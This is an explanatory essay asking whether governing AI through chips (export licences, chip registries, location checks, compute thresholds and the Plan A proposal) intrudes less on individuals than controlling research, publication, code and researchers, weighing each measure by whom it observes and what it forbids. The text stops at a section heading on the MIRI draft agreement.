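# Does governing AI through chips intrude less on individuals than governing knowledge and people?

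## The argument and how to test it

AI governance covers the laws, norms and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. One branch, compute governance, regulates the making, sale, location or use of computer chips, which supply the computing power ("compute") that trains or runs AI systems. In October 2022, for example, the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. A government could also use knowledge-and-people governance, which controls what researchers may study, publish or share, and who may do the work.

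Advocates of governing AI through chips mostly defend it as practical. Some also say it spares individuals, because the burden falls on a few large companies while citizens keep their privacy and researchers stay free to think and publish. That claim needs a separate argument, which starts from the inputs to an AI system.

### What goes into an AI system

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the main text on compute governance, lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material, such as text or images. Algorithms are the procedures, written as source code, that determine a model's structure and how it learns. Compute carries out those procedures. Skilled people ("talent") bring the three together, and sometimes they matter more than the hardware. For example, the inventors of the Transformer,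 the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as others already had.

To train a model, a program works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that inference uses most AI compute. Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its workload. The difference matters for privacy because an official who watches only large training runs deals with the few organisations that can afford them, while inference handles ordinary people's requests.

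Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest runs use AI chips, processors built for data-centre AI work that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Commodity hardware means computers and graphics cards that anyone can buy in a shop. As researchers find better methods, algorithmic efficiency improves, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute.

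### Four properties claimed for compute

Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of AI hardware: officials can detect, withhold and measure it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

AI supercomputers are detectable because they are large. In early 2024, one held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. It stood in a data centre that could cover several football fields, needed permits and a large power connection, and was usually visible in satellite images. An algorithm leaves no such trace, since it fits on a few pages and a researcher can memorise it and take it across a border. The paper concedes that an owner can also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that an inspector who finds it still does not know what runs there.

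Excludability means that someone can keep others from using a thing. To use an AI chip, a person must own it or rent time on it from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet, and whoever holds the chip can refuse access or cut it off. While a chip does one customer's work, it cannot give the same computing power to another. But once a researcher publishes an algorithm, every reader can have a full copy almost free, and taking the original off the website doesn't remove those copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

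Quantifying computing power is mostly a matter of counting chips and multiplying by their speed. A US executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A figure like this, above which a rule applies, is called a compute threshold. A company with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, could perform at most about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days. A university with 200 such chips would need nearly sixteen years at full speed to reach 10^26. So an official who knows only how many chips an organisation has, and of what type, can rule out most organisations without asking what any of them computes. Ideas have no comparable unit, and measures of researchers, such as citation counts, work badly.

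The supply chain is concentrated at several points. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and a few large companies dominated cloud computing. Algorithms have no comparable bottleneck, because anyone with the training may think of a new algorithm.

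Sastry and colleagues sum up the comparison in ratings, which are their own judgements and not measurements:

| Input | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, a government could find and exclude researchers more easily than it could algorithms. But the four properties don't measure civil liberties, which partly limit the governance of talent. According to the paper, that governance is "rightly limited by civil liberties like privacy, and freedom of association and thought", with contested exceptions such as student and work visas.

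### From "easier" to "gentler"

The idea of intervening through chips is older than the current AI boom. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from 2012, considered how governments might delay the emulation of human brains on computers by regulating chip factories. It pointed out that fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, and that without their factories the knowledge of how to build better chips would be "sterile".

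The modern version took shape in 2021, when Anderljung and Carlier gathered suggestions from people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford, in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*. In one passage, Markus Anderljung wrote that compute seems "more easily governable" than talent, ideas and data, because it takes up space and energy and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. He also noted that more monitoring of compute may raise privacy concerns. Anderljung and Carlier meant the list for junior researchers looking for a topic and made no strong claims for any of the ideas. Three years later, Sastry and colleagues developed the idea in a long paper centred on the four properties, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) gave a short version for legal and policy readers in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*.

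All of these texts argue that compute is easier for officials to govern, but that doesn't show how governing it would affect everyone else. Advocates such as Heim and colleagues acknowledge that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that some things are better left ungoverned. They claim little intrusion for only one measure, saying that identity checks would put almost no privacy burden on consumers if the checks applied only to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing for AI. Asterisk's earlier essay *How We Can Regulate AI* said that chip-based rules could reduce the dangers without onerous restrictions on small academic projects or startups, which tells us little about the effects on privacy or free expression.

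Brian Chau, a critic of AI regulation, made the general claim about rights in his 2024 review of the Sastry paper, *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, published in From the New World. He called restrictions on hardware "by far the most feasible without severe overruling of constitutional authority and individual rights". He argued that regulating algorithms means telling people that the government will arrest them if they publish research papers or code. Chau credits the paper with the same view of hardware, but this overstates what it says. The closest thing to it in the paper's case for compute is the remark about talent, and the paper lists threats to personal privacy among the risks of compute governance. Chau's concession still carries some weight because he has no wish to make chip controls look good. He also doubts that a government with a register of chips would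 stop at keeping the register.

Ease of control does affect how intrusive enforcement is. Officials who want to stop something small, common and easy to hide have to search a great many people to find it, which isn't necessary for something that fills a data centre. But the four properties make enforcement easier for whoever is in charge, so the same power that lets a careful regulator halt a reckless project would let a careless or malicious one halt a harmless project.

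### The argument in premises

Put in order, the case runs like this:

1. Building the most capable AI systems takes very large amounts of compute.
2. Nearly all of that compute comes from specialised chips that a few firms make and own, and that sit in a limited number of data centres.
3. Officials can find, count and withhold such chips, so they can regulate the most capable systems by placing duties on those firms alone.
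4. Algorithms spread by copying and skill sits in people's heads, so officials who regulate AI through either must watch and restrict what individuals write, share and work on.
5. Watching and restricting a few firms intrudes less on individuals than watching and restricting many people.

Conclusion: governing AI through chips intrudes less on individuals than governing it through knowledge and people.

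Premises 1 and 2 are facts about today's technology and industry. The evidence for premise 1 is good. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the amount of compute used for training and inference correlates with a system's capability, and Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. But no law of nature guarantees this correlation. As recently as 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper on how developers might back up their safety claims, recorded that experts disagreed about how far progress depends on large amounts of computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls compute a useful point of control at present but says it may not remain one, because dangerous work could come to need less of it. In the extreme case, some argue, brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI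 whose learning algorithm resembles the brain's, would need little compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could also change.

Premise 3 is subject to that uncertainty and to some of its own. Counting chips is enough only as long as officials just need to know the size of a training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers the case in which developers' gains come from compute used after that run, including while the model is in use. A rule would then have to count that compute too, which is more intrusive because someone must learn what the compute is for.

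Part of premise 4 can change too, even though copying will stay easy. Frontier AI companies have become more secretive about their methods. While only a handful of firms know an algorithm, a rule about it applies to those firms, much as a chip rule would. Governing knowledge and people affects the public once the knowledge is public, or once officials try to stop outsiders from rediscovering it.

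Premise 5 is a judgement about what counts as intrusion and does not depend on the state of technology. It is less obvious than it sounds, because an inspector who could read everything on one cloud provider's machines would see into the affairs of all its customers.

The conclusion is also only comparative. Chip control could intrude a good deal and still intrude less than the alternative, and the comparison doesn't show whether either would work. The comparison matters most if governments choose one route instead of the other, and they may not. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on AI deployment in any case, with compute rules alongside them. Chau's main complaint about their paper is that they want to regulate more than hardware. If chip rules are added to other rules, it matters less that they are the less intrusive kind.

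### Measuring intrusion

Premise 5 needs a more exact idea of intrusion, meaning the privacy and freedom individuals lose under a rule. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) usefully distinguishes a rule's direct effects from the indirect effects of enforcing it. The essay defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips jointly. A rule directly affects the thing it regulates, as when a ban on cocaine stops people who enjoy the drug from getting it. Enforcement can also expand government power or push people into dangerous evasion. For cocaine, these indirect effects included no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches, sniffer dogs at airports and the drug cartels, and they affected many people who had never used the drug.

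Alexander's counter-example is prescription medicine. American factories that make controlled drugs such as Xanax must register with the government and submit to inspection, and so must pharmacies. These rules have led to paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but not a police state. He expects chip rules to have similar results because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them. The comparison is fair for factories but less reassuring for individuals than he suggests. By his own account, pharmacies enter each sale to a customer in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the drug rules reach named patients as well as manufacturers. The question to test is whether chip rules would stop before reaching individuals.

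Five questions make it possible to compare one rule with another:

1. How many people do officials, or companies acting for them, observe?
2. How much do they learn about each one?
3. What does the rule forbid?
4. How many innocent people do they investigate?
5. How much discretion do officials gain?

A rule's direct effect is what it forbids. The other four questions are mostly about enforcement, and a rule can be very intrusive on one of them and barely intrusive on another. For example, a census of everyone's graphics card would cover millions of people but reveal almost nothing about each. A full inspection of one cloud provider's machines could reveal a great deal about very many people, even though the company is formally the only one being observed.

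For chips, the answer to the second question depends on the method. A know-your-customer check, which requires a seller or cloud provider to establish who its customer is, reveals a name and perhaps the size of an order. Workload verification, which checks what a set of chips is doing, reveals more. An on-chip control, a function built into the chip that reports on it, limits it or switches it off, can reveal a little or a lot, depending on its design. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) condemns controls that examine the user's computations, calling them a violation of privacy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that techniques for protecting users exist, but that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict.

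The third question is whether a rule restricts an object or an activity. A ban on buying ten thousand AI chips denies people something that very few of them could have afforded, while a ban on publishing a proof or working in one's own field removes a freedom that most legal systems treat as basic. This difference is the strongest reason to think chip rules intrude less, and it holds however many people are monitored.

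The answer to the fourth question depends on how many people or companies are checked. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of those who pass through it. Applied to a hundred companies, it sends investigators to about one innocent company. The same check applied to a million people, ten of whom are doing something dangerous, sends them to about ten thousand innocent people. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Heim estimates that fewer than a hundred actors in the world were ordering more than a thousand chips for months at a time. As long as the group being checked is that small, there will be few mistakes.

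Discretion is the hardest of the five to measure, since it concerns what officials could do as well as what they have done. Chau thinks hardware has an advantage here too, because a limit stated in FLOP applies to every company alike, while a licensing agency that decides case by case can favour established firms over newcomers. But this advantage comes from the limit being fixed, so a chip rule that lets an official decide which training runs look risky lacks it.

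## How chip oversight works, and whom each step touches

Before anyone trains a model on an AI chip, a factory makes the chip, a chip company sells it, a data centre houses it, and often a cloud provider rents it out. Governments can ask for records at each step. Records from the early steps mostly describe companies, but a list of cloud customers can include private individuals. The table includes both rules in force and proposals.

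| Step | What goes on record | Who keeps it | Whom it describes | Does a natural person appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Chips made, and who ordered them | Chipmaker, or a registry | Chip designers | Rarely, for example as the owner of a front company |
| Sale | Type, number, destination and recipient | Seller and export office | Corporate buyers | Sometimes, as a broker or smuggling suspect |
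| Data centre | Location, chips and security | Operator and inspectors | Operator | Yes, as an employee |
| Cloud rental | Customer's identity and country | Cloud provider and export office | Customers | Yes, if individuals rent |
| Training run | Amount of compute and safety measures | Developer and regulator | Developer | Rarely |

### Factories and buyers

The factory has the fewest customers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90% as of 2023, so one company's order records cover most of those chips. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry of AI chips, which would also record later owners, and a requirement that cloud providers and developers report the compute used for training. The nineteen co-authors disagree about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

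An order book shows who ordered chips, but not necessarily who ends up with them. According to CSIS, the Chinese technology firm Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. To identify the buyer behind a front company, an investigator has to find out who owns and runs it, which puts people's names on record. But these people are suspects in an evasion case, and there are far fewer of them than computer users.

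### What the January 2026 export rule requires

The main American rules on chips concern exports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau. Officials previously refused these applications by default. They now consider each one on its merits if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

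Scott Alexander uses this rule in Astral Codex Ten to argue that people who call chip regulation dystopian already live with much of it. He lists five duties on chipmakers and says the Trump administration "quietly enacted all of them". The official text supports the gist of his list, but the duties are narrower than he makes them sound:

- **Customer checks.** Alexander describes "bank-style" identity checks by chipmakers on their customers, and by those customers on theirs. The rule concentrates on the second of these. The exporter must send the government a description of how the chips' final recipient will screen its own users and keep out prohibited ones.
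- **Model weights.** A recipient that rents out computing must not transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone whom the licence doesn't name, unless the export office agrees.
- **Physical security.** The exporter must describe the security of the final recipient's site. Alexander places this duty one step further down the chain, on the customers' customers.
- **Laboratory tests.** Alexander writes that "all chips" go to an independent laboratory. Every shipment does need a review, but the laboratory can test a representative sample.

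The larger difference is that these conditions cover only one kind of export to two destinations, and do not apply when Nvidia sells chips to an American cloud company. Alexander acknowledges near the end of his essay that the conditions belonged to a plan for selling certain chips to China, but someone who read only his list would think they covered the whole industry. The rule also loosened the previous policy, so it is weak evidence that Americans have accepted strict chip control at home.

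The exporter must also give the government a list of intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or who have a parent company there. This requirement matters more for individuals than anything on Alexander's list. Remote users are customers who rent the computing hardware over the internet, not people who just ask a chatbot a question. The rule sets no minimum rental size, so if a Chinese cloud provider bought H200s and planned to rent one to a graduate student in Shanghai, the student would apparently belong on the list. This is the clearest case in current American chip law of a government receiving a private person's name because of the hardware that person uses.

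The change probably affects few users. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects about 100 more licence applications a year because of it, although a single application could list many users. The change also gives officials a good deal of discretion. They decide case by case, may check the certifications by "any methods" they think appropriate, and may disqualify a testing laboratory at any time for any reason.

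The Commerce Department had proposed a much wider rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, with details such as name, address and means of payment. The rule would have covered individuals as well as companies. Because it set no minimum purchase, the claim by Heim and colleagues that identity checks barely burden consumers does not apply to it.

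### Bills to track chips after export

A licence does not stop the recipient from reselling the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. It was introduced in May 2025, and a House committee voted 42–0 for it in March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). By November 2026 the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). It was not yet law at the start of December, when Lau, Frame and colleagues described a continuing push in Congress for stricter export controls in the year-end bill (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

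Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that the House committee passed. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The clause does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic site audit. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a smuggler could prepare for the audit.

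Who appears in the record depends partly on the mechanism. The drafted options are inspections of facilities, attestations by companies and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation is a company's statement about its own stock. An inspector sees the building and whoever works there. To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. That is enough to show that a chip is not in China, but it does not reveal who is using the chip or for what.

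The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that this kind of check protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. That is reasonable for the location of a chip in a data centre, since the check gives the rough position of a company's building. But according to CSIS, the version introduced in 2025 would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, and looking for unauthorised use would give them a reason to learn about users.

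Some tracking will happen without the bill. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The same report describes another pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies use such rentals to get computing power they cannot import. This bill could affect individuals more than location tracking would, because officials cannot control rentals without knowing something about the renters. The number of people affected would depend on whether the department regulated only rentals above a certain size.

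### Thresholds for training runs

Rules on training runs apply first to the developer, at the other end of the supply chain. The US requirement to report training runs above 10^26 operations ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that created it. The remaining legal thresholds are in European law and the laws of a few American states.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. These records are about the company and its model. The Act does not require the developer to name the model's users, and nobody needs those names to count the operations.

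California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law mentions employees mainly to protect certain staff from retaliation for reporting dangers. New York's RAISE Act also limits its main duties to large developers.

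A revenue threshold protects small developers in a way a compute threshold cannot. A university group might one day train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its revenue would still be far below $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a well-funded newcomer with no sales would escape the heaviest duties.

### The strict version in Plan A

None of these laws would let a government account for all AI chips. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a system that would. It is a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, including a US–Chinese agreement meant to work even if neither side trusts the other. Alexander summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, but he isn't a neutral reviewer because he wrote some of the scenario's text.

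Chip factories would register with the government, accept inspections and sell only to licensed customers. Those customers would also register and accept inspections, and would need permission to resell chips. Both countries would move their chips, old and new, into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could visit. Each government would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. Companies that train AI would publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop.

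This is much stricter than current law, but most of the extra burden falls on the same companies. The individuals most affected would be data-centre workers. Guards would search people entering or leaving the sites for USB drives, to stop anyone from smuggling out a model's weights. The searches would be a real intrusion on a fairly small workforce, though staff at other high-security sites accept similar ones as a condition of the job. Ordinary users might leave fewer traces than they do now, because Plan A also calls for consumer AI services to retain no user data. Letting auditors check the code without seeing customers' work is a harder problem.

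The system also has to find the chips that companies have already sold. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of them. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would find the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. If that is right, inspectors would not need to search homes or small offices.

Smuggling is a reason to doubt the 1.5% figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI compute. For that amount to be only 1.5% of the world's stock, the stock would have to be 44 million H100-equivalents. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), a newsletter piece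 from a Georgetown University research centre, cites another estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone. Customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, because smugglers try to hide the real buyer.

The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because a smuggled chip can still end up in a large data centre where inspectors would find it, and the total stock will be bigger by the time anyone signs such an agreement. But if the paperwork failed to account for several per cent of chips, governments would have to choose between leaving more of them hidden and investigating more brokers, warehouses and small firms. Plan A leaves some room for the first choice. It calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, although a larger hidden share would presumably shorten that time. An agreement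 that can tolerate missing chips has less need for intrusive searches.

### How few chips and owners

The best evidence that chip rules can leave most people alone is that the chips they target are rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The first figure is the better comparison, because the high-end chips in phones and laptops are the most likely candidates for wider regulation, whereas "all chips" includes the simple ones in cars, toys and kitchen appliances. A rule covering all high-end chips would reach more than a hundred times as many chips as one limited to data-centre AI chips.

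Companies have bought AI chips in very large numbers since 2022, so both shares are probably out of date. But the conclusion would hold even if AI chips had become ten times as common relative to other chips, because they would still be only one in 40,000.

Ownership also appears to be concentrated. The news site The Decoder reports that American technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $725 billion on AI in 2026. This is indirect evidence, because the money also pays for buildings and power, and the figure does not show who owns chips from earlier years. Still, few organisations can match budgets of that size, and the figure fits Heim's estimate that fewer than a hundred actors were placing very large orders.

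A commentary on American export rules from Fudan University in Shanghai predicts a lower limit, with projects buying more than 1,000 chips needing US government approval before seeking an export licence, and applicants having to disclose the data centre's specific purpose. At Alexander's figure of $40,000 per H100, 1,000 chips cost $40 million. A limit at that level would cover many companies besides the technology giants, but hardly any individual buyers.

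These figures cover chips and their owners, which is the right measure for a registry, an export licence or a site inspection. They leave out the people whose work runs on the chips, so the small number of owners is reassuring only as long as officials don't extend oversight to those people.

### What it costs to cross a threshold

A compute threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, so it gradually covers smaller organisations. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting enough computing for 10^26 operations at about $100 million. The arithmetic is easy to follow with a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in a number format common in training:

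10^26 operations ÷ 10^15 operations per second = 10^11 seconds, or about 27.8 million chip-hours

At full speed, a total of $100 million works out to $3.60 per chip-hour. In real training runs, chips lose some of their capacity while waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the job takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million at $1.44 an hour or $139 million at $2 an hour. The original figure is therefore rough and depends on efficiency as well as rent.

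Alexander says the price of a given amount of chip computing power falls by about 30% a year. If chip rental prices have followed that trend since Sastry and colleagues published in early 2024, the cost after *t* years is $100 million × 0.7^*t*. The EU's threshold is one tenth as high, so reaching it costs one tenth as much.

| Date | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
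| Early 2024 | $100 million | $10 million |
| End of 2026 | $37 million | $3.7 million |
| Early 2030 | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| Early 2034 | $2.8 million | $280,000 |

The figures for 2026 and later are projections, and rents can depart from the trend for years when chips are scarce. A quicker way to get more operations per dollar is to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast with the shorter format, so a developer can reach a fixed count of operations for about half the money.

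On this trend, a rule written for the richest companies in the world would apply to a well-funded startup by now and to a university laboratory in the 2030s. It would still not apply to someone with a home computer, because a graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. The projection therefore weakens the claim that a threshold affects only a few very large companies, but for a long time the rule would reach only more organisations, not private citizens.

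Lawmakers can correct the drift. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control. Continually raising the threshold would spare small developers, but improving algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it, and no formula determines which consideration should take priority.

### Leaving out ordinary hardware

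As a first safeguard, Sastry and colleagues propose excluding small-scale AI computing, and all computing unrelated to AI, from the rules. They want governance to concentrate on "industrial-scale" compute. Their definition of AI chips already reflects this exclusion, and the estimate of one chip in 400,000 follows from that definition.

At present, regulators can easily distinguish the machines that need oversight from those they can ignore. As Alexander points out, a device that costs less than $40,000 almost certainly does not contain an H100. Regulators also lose little by ignoring a machine that would take thousands of years to complete one large training run.

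The argument for chip governance depends on this exclusion of consumer chips, because the same measures would intrude on individuals if they applied to home computers. A registry that covered graphics cards as well as data-centre chips would name people, not just companies. A location check would show roughly where a card's owner is, and an inspection would bring an official into someone's bedroom or study. Shops would have to ask for identification before selling a gaming computer. The technology for registration and tracking doesn't prevent any of this, so the rules themselves have to exclude consumer chips.

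Current law does not apply only to data-centre chips. In October 2023 the United States extended its export controls on China to Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that gamers buy in shops, because it was fast enough to cross a performance limit aimed at AI. The restriction fell on exporters and no owner had to register, so it intruded little on individuals. But it shows that a limit based on speed extends beyond data centres as ordinary hardware improves.

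The exclusion also leaves some dangers unaddressed. Sastry and colleagues accept that small amounts of compute could pose major risks, for example in specialised military AI, and that governments will probably need other approaches to those risks. If developers could train general AI on home computers, the gap would be much larger. A government would then have to tolerate it, use other kinds of rules, or regulate consumer hardware, as even Plan A would in some circumstances.

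## What governing knowledge and people would involve

Chip rules cannot stop a researcher from having an idea and writing it down. To control AI research itself, governments could ban lines of work, review or classify papers, restrict the release of code, vet or license researchers, or monitor what researchers do and whom they meet. The fullest plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both AI chips and AI research. Nobody has put it into practice, so the best evidence of how such controls burden people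 comes from nuclear physics, cryptography and patents.

### The instruments one by one

A research ban forbids people to work on a question, whatever equipment they use. Scientists have sometimes agreed to limits themselves. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists drew up voluntary guidelines on combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. To enforce a ban, a state has to know what people are working on, which is hard in machine learning because an experiment may need only a computer and a few pages of code. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with publication and funding. Cutting off public grants is the mildest form of ban, since officials would read only grant applications and researchers could continue with private money.

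Reviewing or classifying papers restricts what people may tell others. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person worked it out without government documents. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on unclassified sources, but a judge blocked the article for about six months. The government then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment.

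The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows a closer count of the people affected. If the head of an interested agency thinks that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and the application, as a notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains. The inventor may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, publishes the Patent Office's figures:

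| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The video discussion *Your patent sucks*, a weaker source, lists 6,543 orders in effect and 18 on private inventors for fiscal 2025. The total keeps growing because agencies renew most old orders each year.

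Most secrecy orders apply to inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), and those inventors could expect some secrecy. Private inventors, who had no such warning, received 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024. Few people were affected, but each lost the right to talk about their own work. The Federation calls these orders constitutionally suspect and notes that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how far the secrecy extends.

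Secrecy screening of patents is light. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports 600,000 patent applications a year and quotes a former commissioner of patents as saying that only a few dozen of his office's roughly 10,000 employees worked on secrecy. Even the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024 amount to about one for every 1,700 applications. But patent applicants have already chosen to show their work to the government, while AI researchers mostly post their papers online without seeking approval. A similar review of AI papers would make them submit unpublished work to officials for the first time.

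Restrictions on code have a precedent in cryptography. Until 1996, American arms-export rules classed cryptographic techniques as defence articles, which kept private companies from developing and using them more widely. American courts have since treated source code as speech, including a federal appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). A restriction on AI code would also affect many people outside professional research. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, had 8 million users in April 2025. If the law required the site to block forbidden code, the site would have to check everyone's uploads to find a few dangerous ones.

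Vetting or licensing would determine who may do the work. The United States already does this in a limited way. Its "deemed export" rule requires an American organisation to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign person. The requirement depends on the person's nationality, regardless of what they intend to do with the technology. Licensing AI researchers would probably also involve questions about their foreign ties.

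In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions. The department ended it in February 2022. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire*. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey has no earlier baseline, and worried people may have been more likely to answer.

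The University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, surveyed 1,949 scientists in 2021. About 51% of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. General distrust of government among academics cannot explain so large a gap. The China Initiative was a programme of prosecutions, so a licensing scheme with clear rules might frighten people less. But prosecutors charged far fewer people than appear from the surveys to have been afraid, so counting only those whom officials investigate would miss most of the harm. Many AI researchers come from China, so scrutiny of foreign ties would affect a large part of the field.

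Monitoring can reveal more about each person than any other instrument, though it forbids nothing by itself. It can also come with benefits for the people monitored. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, tried to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs and in touch with foreign colleagues. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for tracking AI researchers' employment and for paying people who lose their jobs under a ban.

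| Instrument | Whom officials observe | What they learn | What the rule forbids | Where officials have discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | People in the banned field and near it | Research topics | Working on a question | Defining the field |
| Review of papers | Everyone who submits a paper | Unpublished results | Publishing some of them | Deciding what is dangerous |
| Code restriction | Everyone who posts relevant code | The code | Sharing some of it | Deciding which code counts |
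| Vetting or licensing | Everyone who wants to do the work | Background and foreign ties | Working without approval | Judging who can be trusted |
| Monitoring | Researchers, and whomever they deal with | Jobs, projects and contacts | Nothing directly | Choosing whom to watch |

By the criteria set out earlier, governing knowledge and people would intrude most through what the rules forbid, because every instrument except monitoring restricts thinking, speaking or working.

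### The MIRI draft agreement

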